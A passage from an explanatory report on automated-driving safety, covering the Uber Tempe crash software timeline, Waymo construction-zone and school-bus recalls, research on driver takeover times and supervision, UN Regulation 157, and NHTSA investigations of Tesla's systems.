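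An engineer can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, but the detector will then miss more novel situations. Another option is to delay action, as Uber's engineers did. Waiting for a second or third alarm filters out momentary glitches, but at 40 miles per hour each additional check takes nearly a second, during which the car travels another 16 metres.

### The crash in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car, a modified Volvo XC90, was driving itself at about 44 miles per hour along North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. A 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk. The car's radar detected her from about 350 feet (107 metres) away, 5.6 seconds before the car hit her. The car's data show how the software classified her after that.

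| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the neighbouring lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the neighbouring lane |
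| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The software never classified her as a pedestrian, but the wrong labels did less harm than the rules that depended on them. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object, so it could not detect that she was moving steadily across the road. It treated unknown objects as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path. It predicted that a bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along the lane. The design did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to watch for them.

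At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her. At 1.2 seconds this was no longer possible, and the software registered an emergency. It then did nothing for one second. Uber had programmed this delay, called action suppression, because it was concerned that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The delay also gave the operator a chance to take over, but the system did not alert the operator when the delay began.

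After the delay, the software still could not prevent the collision within its braking limit of 7 metres per second squared. Its design did not allow hard braking just to reduce the severity of an impact, so it sounded an alert and began a plan to slow down gradually, with 0.2 seconds left before impact. The car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour and killed her.

One of the LessWrong commenters said that the system detected something unusual and then froze for a second. The NTSB report supports this description of the last moments, but the longer failure came earlier, when the software tracked the woman for 4.4 seconds without registering any danger. Removing the one-second delay alone would not have prevented the crash, because avoiding her 1.2 seconds before impact already required harder braking than the design permitted. The software also limited how quickly braking could build up, to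 5 metres per second squared in each second, so it would have needed 1.4 seconds to go from no braking to its maximum.

Uber relied on the operator to catch such errors. She was streaming a television show on her phone, and had spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the centre console. She looked down again about six seconds before the impact and looked up with one second left. She turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the collision and braked 0.7 seconds after it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start responding and prevent the crash. It named her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. The contributing factors were Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of its operators, Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing, and the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk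 while impaired by drugs.

The Volvo also had a separate emergency braking system, which might have acted as an independent monitor. Uber switched it off whenever its own software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo ran these simulations itself and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but Thatcham Research, a British test organisation, also found on a closed course that a standard XC90 avoided a dummy with a bicycle or slowed considerably before hitting it.

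After the crash, Uber resolved the radar conflict and left Volvo's system on. Its own software now kept an object's earlier positions when the classification changed, accounted for the possibility that pedestrians might cross anywhere, and braked in an emergency without the delay, even if braking could only reduce the force of the impact. In Uber's simulation, the new software recognised the woman 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and prevented the crash. The company reported no increase in false alarms, although it was then testing at no more than 25 miles per hour.

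### Stopping for anything solid

Uber's repairs support the argument from the LessWrong thread that a car can brake for an object without knowing what it is. Radar and lidar measure how far away an object is, and repeated measurements show how it is moving, however the classifier labels it. A cautious system could treat every solid object as an obstacle, keep tracking it when its label changes, and brake if its path might cross the car's. In Tempe, the sensors supplied the positions such a system would have needed.

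This rule works for many strange things, such as fallen loads, escaped animals and a mattress in the fast lane, without engineers having to foresee each one. It can also cause false alarms, because a cloud of steam or a drifting plastic bag may look solid enough to trigger the brakes. The rule works less well for things that are not yet in the way. A child and a fire hydrant at the kerb are both solid and stationary, but the car should be readier to brake for the child.

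The rule does not help when there is nothing solid to hit. Floodwater, like that in San Antonio, can look like a flat, open surface. A car responding to a road worker's signal, as in Koopman's stop-sign example, may keep a safe distance from the worker but still set off too early. Some special traffic rules also forbid cars from entering an empty stretch of road. Two of Waymo's recalls concern such dangers.

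### Closed freeway lanes

In the spring of 2026, Waymo cars drove into freeway construction zones on at least three days. Jacobs reports in *Waymo is recalling almost 3,900 robotaxis for driving into freeway construction zones* that the first incident happened on 11 April and five more followed in Phoenix on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones and into lanes where construction was under way.

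Waymo's recall filing with NHTSA, which covers 3,871 vehicles, lists two possible causes. One is "failing to recognize the construction zone", which is a silent failure. The other is that the software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. In that case, a car might correctly identify the construction zone and enter it anyway, much as the San Antonio car did with the water. A better novelty detector would help with the first problem but not necessarily the second, because the software must also rank the dangers correctly.

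Cars that run the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same kind of place, which is another difference from human drivers. The clusters on 19 April and 18 May illustrate this. If the first car gets through without raising an alarm, the next car gets no warning from the first car's behaviour.

Jacobs reports that Waymo restricted freeway driving shortly after the April incidents, so the seven Bay Area cars entered the roadworks after the first limits were in place. The company's safety board approved the recall on 8 June. At that point Waymo planned additional operating procedures and software that would detect construction zones better, recognise when the car was already inside one and behave more suitably there.

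### Stopped school buses

Drivers in the United States generally must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm extended, and wait until the signals end. The bus is easy to see, but the rule exists to protect children who may be about to walk out from behind it.

In Atlanta, a Waymo car with nobody at the wheel stopped for a school bus and then drove around it, which prompted a federal investigation. According to NHTSA, the car crossed in front of the bus, close to students who were getting off, and continued past the extended stop arm on the other side. In Austin, the school district documented 19 cases of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo in a letter whether it had stopped driving at school times, as the district had requested, and whether it would recall the software.

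Waymo issued a recall in December 2025. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus "would proceed again" before the bus had switched off its lights or withdrawn its arm. The software detected a reason to stop but then wrongly treated it as over. The filing also mentions features that keep Waymo's cars from impeding priority vehicles, which suggests that a rule about clearing the way may have conflicted with the rule about waiting.

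The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, according to the NTSB, which opened its own investigation. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* reports that the affected software ran from the 20 August 2025 release until the 5 November release, so an update may have introduced the fault. If so, software can lose the ability to handle a situation it once handled, and a developer has to repeat old tests after every release.

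All the cars had the new software by 17 November, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*, but the violations continued. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports 23 violations in Austin by late January and another nine in Atlanta since May 2025. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, NHTSA later opened an inquiry into whether the repair had worked, because most of the incidents it was reviewing happened after Waymo had completed the repair. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

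Waymo says that none of these violations caused a collision, and it claimed in January that its cars performed better around school buses than human drivers do. Its cars pass thousands of school buses safely each week, so the failures are a small share of the encounters. The failures in Austin became known because the buses had video cameras. Outsiders rarely have such an independent record of situations that a car might get wrong.

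In one of the Austin violations, the software asked for help in time, and the mistake was a remote agent's. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that had its lights flashing and its stop arms out. While stopped, the car asked a remote assistance agent in Michigan, "Is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered no, and the car drove past the bus, according to the preliminary NTSB findings in Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

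## How well do drivers take over when the car asks?

A level 3 car's fallback usually begins with a takeover request to a driver who may be reading or watching a film. The danger of this fallback, *f* in the model of risk per mile, depends largely on what the driver does in the next few seconds.

### From the signal to steady steering

Suppose a level 3 car is travelling at 100 km/h on a motorway when it issues a takeover request with a time budget of seven seconds. The car will cover 194 metres in that time. Its driver, who is typing a message, has to:

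1. notice the signal;
2. look up from the phone;
3. put the phone down, grip the wheel and move a foot to the pedals;
4. work out what is happening on the road;
5. decide whether to brake, steer or simply drive on;
6. do it;
7. bring the car back under steady control.

These steps overlap. Drivers grip the wheel early because doing so takes almost no information beyond the signal itself, and the wheel is always in the same place. Understanding the road takes longer because the driver has to look in several directions. A glance in the mirror shows where the car behind is, but the driver has to watch it for a moment to judge how fast it is approaching. A driver can therefore have both hands on the wheel and still not know why the car signaled.

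The usual measurement is takeover time, which *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a systematic review, defines as the interval between the request and the driver's first conscious input. Many experimenters record that input when the driver turns the wheel by 2 degrees or presses the brake pedal by 10%. A driver who tugs at the wheel in alarm could meet this criterion without understanding the situation, and the measurement ends before the driver regains steady control.

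*Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) reports that drivers who were more aware of the traffic were quicker in the early steps of a takeover, redirecting their gaze and operating the mode switch. Takeover time depended more on how much mental capacity their other task left free. A driver who knew roughly what the traffic was doing but was absorbed in another task might therefore look up quickly and still act late.

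### How long do drivers take?

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) has the largest collection of results. It combines 129 studies with 4,556 participants and gives an average takeover time for each of 520 experimental conditions. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds, in which a car at 100 km/h travels 76 metres.

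To find out what causes such differences, the researchers compared conditions within the same study. The table gives the average changes.

| Change in the experiment | Change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| A longer time budget | +1.35 s |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand, compared with staying alert* | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic nearby* | +0.49 s |
| A visual task that leaves the hands free | +0.29 s |
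| A request, compared with no request | −0.58 s |
| A request that the driver can anticipate* | −0.54 s |
| Second takeover instead of first | −1.00 s |
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual signal alone* | −1.41 s |

\* Five or fewer studies.

Drivers take much longer to take over when they are holding a phone than when they are watching a film on a fixed screen. This is partly because they have to move their arms to the wheel, which Zhang and other researchers found in another experiment took longer than perceiving and processing the signal. A regulator could allow videos on the car's own display but not on a handheld phone, and Zhang and colleagues recommend forbidding handheld tasks wherever a takeover may be urgent. They found no consistent effect of age, even when comparing people in their twenties with people around 70.

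They also fitted a statistical model in which each factor multiplies the takeover time. Its baseline is an urgent request with a sound, in a level 3 or higher car with no other road users to consider, to a driver doing a hands-free visual task. The expected time is 2.15 seconds. A handheld device multiplies it by 1.26 and surrounding traffic by 1.20, so a driver with both would take about

2.15 × 1.26 × 1.20 ≈ 3.3 seconds.

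The phone adds only 0.56 seconds to the baseline in this model, less than half the average in the table. The model controls for urgency and other differences between studies, and its baseline is an emergency, when people hurry.

### How much time is enough?

Drivers take longer to take over when the car gives them more time. Zhang and colleagues cite a review by Eriksson and Stanton in which drivers took an average of 2.05 seconds when they had four seconds to respond, and 3.04 seconds when they had seven. In an experiment with a 60-second countdown, the average was 19.8 seconds, presumably because a minute gives drivers time to finish a sentence, adjust the seat and check the mirrors before taking the wheel.

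A short takeover time is a poor sign of safety, so a company can't show that its handovers are safe by showing that they are fast. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, links shorter times to harsher braking and steering, more wandering within the lane and a moderate increase in crashes. Speed may not cause these problems, since an emergency forces drivers to act both quickly and roughly.

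The two meta-analyses differ on some of the causes. The review of 51 studies found that urgent requests lengthened takeover times by 36.7% and heavier traffic shortened them, whereas Zhang and colleagues found the opposite for both. The averages evidently depend on which experiments reviewers include and how they classify them.

Researchers also disagree about how much warning drivers need. According to one earlier review, less than seven seconds is too little for a fully distracted driver, and according to another, ten seconds is adequate. In recent experiments, *Impact of SA-related visual characteristics on driver takeover reaction time* used five seconds, on the grounds that this was enough to begin a response without encouraging too much reliance on the system. *The Effects of Landmark Salience on Drivers' Spatial Cognition and Takeover Performance* used seven, because some studies favoured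 a longer warning. Part of the disagreement may come from differences in what drivers are expected to do in that time. In the five-second experiment, timing stopped when the driver pressed a "takeover" button, which requires much less than finding a safe way round an obstacle.

### Evidence from real cars

Almost all of these results come from driving simulators. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car. Simulators let researchers stage crashes safely, but participants know they can't be hurt and may feel the car's movements only weakly or not at all.

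A Stanford team tested the last step, regaining steady control, in a real car. *Motor learning affects Car-To-Driver handover in automated vehicles*, by Russell, Harbott and colleagues, examined what happens when the steering responds differently from the last time the driver was in control. According to Popular Science's *New study*, 22 drivers took part. The car drove itself to the start of a 15-second course and handed over to the driver, who steered along a straight section and changed lanes on a cue. While the car was driving itself, the researchers could make the steering more sensitive, so that the driver needed to turn the wheel less, as at a higher speed.

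Drivers who met the more sensitive steering overshot their first large movement and then swung the wheel back and forth to correct it. They adapted over repeated runs. When the researchers restored the original steering for another six runs, the same drivers turned the wheel too little, according to Ben-Gurion University. Ilana Nisky, one of the researchers, who works at the university, said that knowing about the change isn't enough, because the body has to learn the new response through experience.

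Nobody left the course, so the experiment doesn't show that such errors cause crashes. It also tested a simple manoeuvre in an experimental car that, according to the Stanford release *Taking back control of an autonomous car affects human steering behavior* (2016), did not represent any system then available. But a similar situation could easily occur on a motorway. Someone might hand control to the car in a traffic jam and get it back at 120 km/h, when the same turn of the wheel moves the car sideways much faster. The overshoot would then come while the driver was trying to avoid something.

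More recent road tests show that a car can ask too late for the driver to take over in time. In *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, published in 2025, researchers drove two cars into situations at the limits of their systems. In the situations that led the cars out of their lanes, one car issued its request an average of 0.56 seconds before it crossed the line, and the other 0.47 seconds. All 520 average takeover times that Zhang and colleagues collected are longer than either. A simulator study that gives drivers seven seconds assumes that the car detects its problem seven seconds ahead, which these cars did not do in those situations.

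### How many drivers would be late?

The danger comes from the slowest drivers, so the spread of takeover times matters more than the average. Even if drivers have seven seconds and take 2.72 on average, the slowest may not take over in time.

Takeover times have a long tail on the slow side. Zhang and colleagues found that a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve, fits their averages better than an ordinary bell curve. With this distribution, the share of drivers who miss a budget of *B* seconds is

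1 − Φ((ln *B* − μ) / σ),

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the logarithms and Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*.

The collected averages have a mean of 2.72 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds, which gives μ = 0.876 and σ = 0.500. That standard deviation measures only the differences between experimental conditions. Drivers also differ within each condition, so the true spread is wider. In two experiments that Zhang and colleagues cite, the standard deviation among drivers was 28% and 47% of the mean. If we assume it is 40% in every condition, μ becomes 0.801 and σ becomes 0.631.

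| Time budget | Late, bell curve, conditions only | Late, log-normal, conditions only | Late, log-normal, individual drivers included |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 s | 19% | 15% | 18% |
| 7 s | 0.2% | 1.6% | 3.5% |
| 10 s | 1 in 4 million | 0.2% | 0.9% |

The three calculations use the same mean and give nearly the same result for a four-second budget. For a ten-second budget, the figure in the last column is more than 30,000 times the figure in the first. Anyone who plans for rare failures by looking at averages or assuming a bell curve may be badly wrong.

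The last column probably exaggerates the share who miss the shortest budget, because people hurry when they have little time. Eriksson and Stanton found an average of 2.05 seconds for four-second budgets. With that average and the same 40% spread, only about 3% would be late. But these averages leave out participants who never reacted. If one driver in 100 is asleep or ill, the share who miss a ten-second budget rises from 0.9% to 1.9%, and a somewhat longer budget would hardly help those drivers.

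A late takeover doesn't necessarily lead to a crash. In the earlier worked example, the imaginary car matched the human benchmark when one fallback in 1,440 led to an injury crash. If 3.5% of drivers take over late and every on-time takeover is harmless, the car stays within that limit only if fewer than about one late takeover in 50 ends in an injury crash. Zhang and colleagues warn that their data can't establish what time budget is safe, so the percentages here illustrate the calculation and don't predict how any particular car will perform.

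### Why experiments may flatter drivers

Participants in takeover experiments know that a takeover is coming. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) describes a simulator experiment at Delft University of Technology in which the car drove itself at 100 km/h. Participants did a memory task while the car drove, and were told to drop it as soon as the takeover request came. The request came 30 to 60 seconds after automated driving began, and each participant repeated the procedure for a total of nine requests. On a real motorway, a driver's first request might come after an hour, or after several months of owning the car.

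Drivers in the experiments that Zhang and colleagues reviewed took over about one second faster on their second attempt. Of the 129 studies, 92 tested the same people under more than one condition, so many of the averages include repeat takeovers. One way to correct for this is to add a second to every takeover time, which has the same effect as taking a second off every budget. The share of late drivers in the last column of the table would then rise to 32% for four seconds, 5.8% for seven and 1.4% for ten. This overcorrects, since many of the averages already include first takeovers, but it shows how much a single second changes the result.

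Simulators may also bias the results in the other direction. Drivers who feel no danger have less reason to hurry, so they might respond faster on a real road. We don't know the size of either effect well enough to assume that the two cancel out.

How well drivers take over also depends on the situation. A planned motorway exit is relatively easy because the car can announce it a minute ahead, the road looks ordinary when the driver looks up, and the driver only has to keep driving. A sudden obstacle is harder, but experiments typically use one that is easy to recognise, such as two crashed vehicles blocking the lane.

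A novel situation can make every step of a takeover harder at once. The car may recognise it late, which leaves the driver less time. The driver then has to interpret a scene that the software could not, and may see no obvious reason for the request. In the flooded lane, the driver might have five seconds to make sense of the water and the road worker's gestures. A person may well understand this scene better than the software, but the software should be compared with a person who has just put down a phone.

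British proposals for the guidance to the new UN rules on automated driving would allow this kind of handover. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the April 2026 draft requires systems to detect and respond to instructions from people such as road workers, and lets some systems respond by handing control to the person serving as the fallback.

### What Regulation 157 adds

Defenders of level 3 can accept most of these findings and reply that a well-designed car does not ask an unprepared driver to take over in an emergency. It operates only where requests are rarely urgent, checks that the driver is available, and handles the situation itself if the driver doesn't respond. Riender Happee, one of the researchers behind the 129-study meta-analysis, came close to this view in Robohub's *Split-second decisions* (2017). He said that people did not always perform as required, even in a limited number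 of tests, and that his project was close to concluding that the car must always be ready to resolve the situation. If cameras showed that the driver was in no state to take over, the car could stop in the safety lane instead.

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) turns much of this into rules for automated lane keeping systems. Drivers can activate these systems only on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. This removes many of the situations that make city driving hard, including the flooded street in its original form. According to *ALKS*, a page from the Dutch vehicle authority RDW, the first version allowed speeds up to 60 km/h in a single lane, and the later one allows speeds up to 130 km/h and lane changes.

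The regulation separates planned events, such as a motorway exit, from unplanned ones, such as roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings or a load falling from a truck. All of them require a takeover request, which must not itself endanger anyone. The system must also control equipment that helps the driver resume driving, such as the wipers, lights and demister. If the driver doesn't take over during the transition, the car performs a minimal risk manoeuvre.

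For a sudden danger, the car can't wait for the driver. The regulation speaks of an imminent collision risk when braking at less than 5 metres per second squared would no longer prevent the collision, and the system then carries out an emergency manoeuvre. Low speed makes both the warning and the emergency stop easier:

| Speed | Distance covered in 10 seconds | Distance to stop at 5 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
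| 60 km/h | 167 m | 28 m |
| 130 km/h | 361 m | 130 m |

A car whose sensors have a range of 100 metres has ample room to stop from 60 km/h even if its driver does nothing, but not from 130 km/h. The regulation therefore limits the system's maximum operating speed according to its sensors' capability and the surrounding conditions.

These rules deal better with drivers who respond late or not at all than with drivers who respond badly. The driver can override the system at any time, so if a startled driver grabs the wheel after two seconds and swerves into the next lane, the system treats the handover as successful and never begins the automatic stop. The rules also depend on detection. Regulation 157 describes an unplanned event as one "assumed as very likely in happening", which doesn't fit an unforeseen situation, although the general duty to manage all situations still covers it. The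 automatic stop also carries a risk.

### Few buyers for level 3

The restrictions that make takeovers easier also make the system less useful. BMW's Personal Pilot L3, introduced in March 2024 for €6,000, worked only on motorways with separated carriageways and only up to 60 km/h, according to heise online's *Autonomous Driving*. BMW removed it with the 2026 facelift of the 7 Series. BMWBlog's *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that Joachim Post, BMW's head of development, said too few customers bought it. A cheaper level 2 system let drivers take their hands off the wheel at up to 130 km/h, though they had to keep watching the road.

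Safety measures account for much of the price of a level 3 car. It needs extra sensors and a second set of brakes, steering, power supply and control units, so that a single fault doesn't leave it without control while the driver is looking elsewhere. BMW is still developing level 3 but expects it to remain uncommon.

Mercedes offered Drive Pilot on the S-Class and EQS, and from the end of 2024 the system could drive at up to 95 km/h in Germany. It was the only eyes-off system for private cars in the United States until Mercedes suspended it in January 2026, according to Dnistran, in *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead*. Jacobs, in *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now*, attributes the decision to rising costs, limited usability and changes among suppliers. By November 2026 Mercedes was instead introducing hands-free motorway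 assistance at up to 130 km/h, as Business Motoring's *Mercedes-Benz starts hands-free motorway driving rollout* reports. Stellantis cancelled its level 3 programme in 2025, according to Carscoops.

China is moving in the other direction, though slowly. In December 2025 its industry ministry approved two level 3 models, an Arcfox from BAIC for Beijing and a car from Changan for Chongqing. The People's Daily article *China makes significant progress toward commercial application of autonomous driving* gives their limits as 80 km/h on designated highways and expressways in Beijing, and 50 km/h in congestion in Chongqing. Drivers may look away briefly but may not close their eyes for long, leave the seat or undo the seat belt. If the system detects any of these, it issues a takeover request. A driver who has fallen asleep may not respond, so the car also needs to be able to cope without a response.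 Changan says that its backup systems can slow and stop the car after a single fault in the main controller or the steering.

As of February 2026, private buyers could not get these cars. A Changan manager said in People's Daily's *中国の自動運転技術の商業化応用に向けた決定的な一歩* that only pilot operators could run them, on set routes, although the public could book rides. Lambert (2026) reports in *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027* that Volkswagen received a permit to test level 3 in Hefei in October and aims to deliver cars in 2027. General Motors plans to introduce eyes-off driving on the 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ, according to *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ* (Walford, 2026).

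BMW and Mercedes cited money and demand as the reasons for the withdrawals in Germany and the United States, so the withdrawals don't show whether takeovers went well or badly. To estimate *f* for a level 3 car, BMW or Mercedes would have to publish how many requests its cars issued, how many drivers answered late or not at all, and how many people were hurt in the following minute. A crash count alone would not be enough, because a system that few people bought and that worked mostly in slow traffic could have an excellent record after making few urgent requests.

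## How well do drivers supervise a car that gives no warning?

A level 3 car signals its driver to take over, but a level 2 car may steer towards a barrier, or keep its speed towards a stopped fire engine, and give no warning because its software has detected nothing unusual. The main protection against such a failure is a driver who takes over without being asked, so *u*, the danger of a missed situation in the model of risk per mile, depends largely on how well the driver supervises.

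Without a takeover request to signal when to look up, a supervising driver has to keep watching the road. The driver also has to know what the car should be doing and decide whether a strange movement is a mistake. Drivers who intervene at every small wobble get little benefit from the system, but waiting to be certain may use up the seconds needed to steer away.

### Why people stop watching

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the job of supervising automation in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), long before anyone could buy a car that steered itself. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, where computers controlled the process and people watched the computers. She wrote that designers who thought people unreliable automated as much as they could and left the operator with "the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate".

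One of those tasks was watching for rare faults. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little was happening. She concluded that an automatic alarm has to watch for unlikely faults, and then asked who would notice when the alarm itself failed. When a level 2 car fails silently, the driver has to notice the fault without an alarm.

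Drivers supervise less well as they gain experience with the car. If a car makes one dangerous error every 5,000 miles and travels at 65 miles per hour, its driver has to watch for an average of about 77 hours per error. Nearly every time the driver checks the road, the car is driving well, and looking at a phone for ten seconds nearly always causes no harm.

Skill also fades without practice. Bainbridge noted that experienced operators changed a process with a few smooth adjustments, whereas beginners overcorrected and made it swing around its target. An expert who has only watched for a long time may become a beginner again. Something has usually gone wrong by the time the operator has to take over, so the job then needs more skill than usual. The operator also needs an up-to-date picture of the process, and Bainbridge mentions manual operators who came in 15 to 30 minutes before their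 shift to build one.

Two of her conclusions apply directly to cars. Automatic systems "should fail obviously", because a system that compensates for a growing fault can hide it until nobody can control it. The most successful systems may also need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get so little practice.

Bainbridge based her argument on research on industrial operators. Drivers have some advantages over them, since a road offers more to look at than a row of steady dials, and most owners of level 2 cars still drive by hand on some trips. But plant operators had training and often had minutes to work out what was wrong. For failures that develop within seconds, Bainbridge thought only a reliable automatic response would be adequate. She wrote that if engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, they should not build the process.

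### Google's commuters

In autumn 2012, Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, lent its cars to employees from outside the team for the freeway part of their commutes. Waymo's *Why we’re aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015) describes the trial. The volunteers promised in writing to pay attention all the time, and they knew that cameras were filming them. One still turned round while the car was travelling at 65 miles per hour to search the back seat for a laptop to charge his phone.

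John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, showed reporters videos from 2013 of employees napping, putting on makeup and using their phones in cars travelling at up to 56 miles per hour. According to Arab News' *Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel* (2017), a couple of days after the nap the company gave up on having the car hand control back to the driver. Krafcik said that people found it hard to take over because they had "lost contextual awareness". From then on, the project worked only on cars that need no human driver.

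Markoff's *Robot Cars Can't Count on Us in an Emergency* reports two former Google engineers' accounts of employees climbing into the back seat and out of an open window. David Rosenthal's blog post *Techno-hype part 1* (2017) quotes a longer extract from the article, in which a company spokesman disputes the stories that went beyond the kind of behaviour Google had described.

The videos show that a signed promise and a camera did not keep every driver attentive, but they cannot show how common the lapses were. None of these accounts gives the number of drivers or the share of time they spent distracted. Waymo says it also made its decision because it wanted to serve people who cannot drive.

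### What happens after a few weeks

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation, worked with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's AgeLab to measure how drivers' attention changes as they get used to partial automation. In their first study, ten volunteers drove a Volvo S90 for four weeks. The car's Pilot Assist system steers within the lane and keeps a set distance from the car ahead, but the driver must watch the road and hold the wheel.

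After a month, drivers using Pilot Assist were more than three times as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel. These figures come from IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), which the institute corrected after finding errors in how its researchers had coded the video. The exact multiples are unreliable because there were only ten drivers, and the second may be so large because drivers very rarely took both hands off the wheel at first.

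Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025), in *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, applied the same method to groups of ten, ten and nine drivers. The first two groups were more distracted with Pilot Assist in the second fortnight than in the first. According to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), the third group was highly distracted from the start and, while Pilot Assist was on, spent more than 30% of the time doing things such as eating or using electronics. This group had a version with updated attention reminders, but the researchers had also recruited it from people who drove a lot on highways, where the system works best, so they could not separate the effect of the new software from differences between the drivers.

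Another IIHS study suggests how drivers can defeat such reminders. Fourteen people who had never used partial automation drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month, including just over 12,000 miles on Autopilot. At the time, Autopilot monitored attention only by measuring the turning force on the steering wheel. It issued 3,858 warnings, about one every three miles, and roughly half came when the driver had at least one hand on the wheel.

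The drivers soon learned to nudge the wheel in time to stop a reminder from escalating. From the first week to the fourth, the rate of initial reminders rose by 26%, but the rate of escalated warnings fell by 64%. Around the time of each reminder, drivers looked away, did other things and took both hands off the wheel more often than before. A company that counted only escalations would wrongly conclude that its customers had become more attentive. One driver did not learn the timing and accounted for 12 of the 16 occasions on which the system locked somebody out for the rest of the trip.

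A survey also found that regular users of Tesla's, Cadillac's and Nissan's systems often treated their cars as fully self-driving, according to CollisionWeek's *IIHS Reports Many People Treat Partially Automated Vehicles as Self-Driving* (2022).

All these studies measured drivers' habits and what they did with their hands and eyes. None of them tested whether drivers would catch a deliberately introduced error, so they do not show how often inattention leads to a crash. Drivers may wait for quiet stretches of road before turning to something else, although the software can make mistakes there too.

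### The Autopilot and Full Self-Driving investigations

Crash investigations start with errors that nobody caught. Tesla sells two systems that require constant supervision, Autopilot and the more capable Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. The US regulator NHTSA has opened several investigations into them.

| Subject | Opened | Vehicles | Crashes | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot at emergency scenes | August 2021 | About 765,000 | 11 at the opening | Recall of 2,031,220 vehicles in December 2023; inquiry into the remedy from April 2024 |
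| FSD in poor visibility | October 2024 | 2.4 million, later 3.2 million | 4 at the opening, 9 by March 2026 | Engineering analysis from March 2026; request for more information in July 2026 |
| FSD and traffic violations | October 2025 | 2.88 million | 14, with 23 people injured | Preliminary evaluation |

NHTSA began investigating Autopilot after Teslas hit stopped emergency vehicles at scenes marked by warning lights, flares or cones. Tesla disagreed with NHTSA's analysis but recalled the cars to strengthen the controls against misuse. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) reports that NHTSA then questioned whether the remedy was adequate, because cars that had received it still crashed.

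NHTSA's visibility inquiry is the most relevant to silent failures. FSD includes software meant to detect when glare, fog or dust has impaired the cameras. NHTSA is examining whether it can do so and alert the driver "with sufficient time to respond". In the crashes the agency had reviewed, the software either failed to detect the problem or gave no alert "until immediately before the crash occurred", according to the filing quoted in *Tesla's Full Self-Driving is on the cusp of a recall*. Drivers who relied on an alert would therefore have responded too late.

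On 18 March, NHTSA upgraded its investigation of Tesla's FSD to an engineering analysis, the step that typically precedes a recall, according to the agency's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). One of the nine crashes was fatal. FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system* reports that the agency was also checking six others. Tesla has changed the software, but CBT News' *NHTSA escalates Tesla FSD investigation after additional crashes* reports that the change might have prevented only three of the nine. On 2 July, NHTSA asked Tesla for more information and still described the failure as "potential".

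The traffic inquiry started from 58 reports of cars running red lights, changing lanes against traffic and similar violations, according to Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026). In six of these reports, a Tesla entered a junction on red and hit another vehicle. In March 2026, FSD was under three investigations at once, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*.

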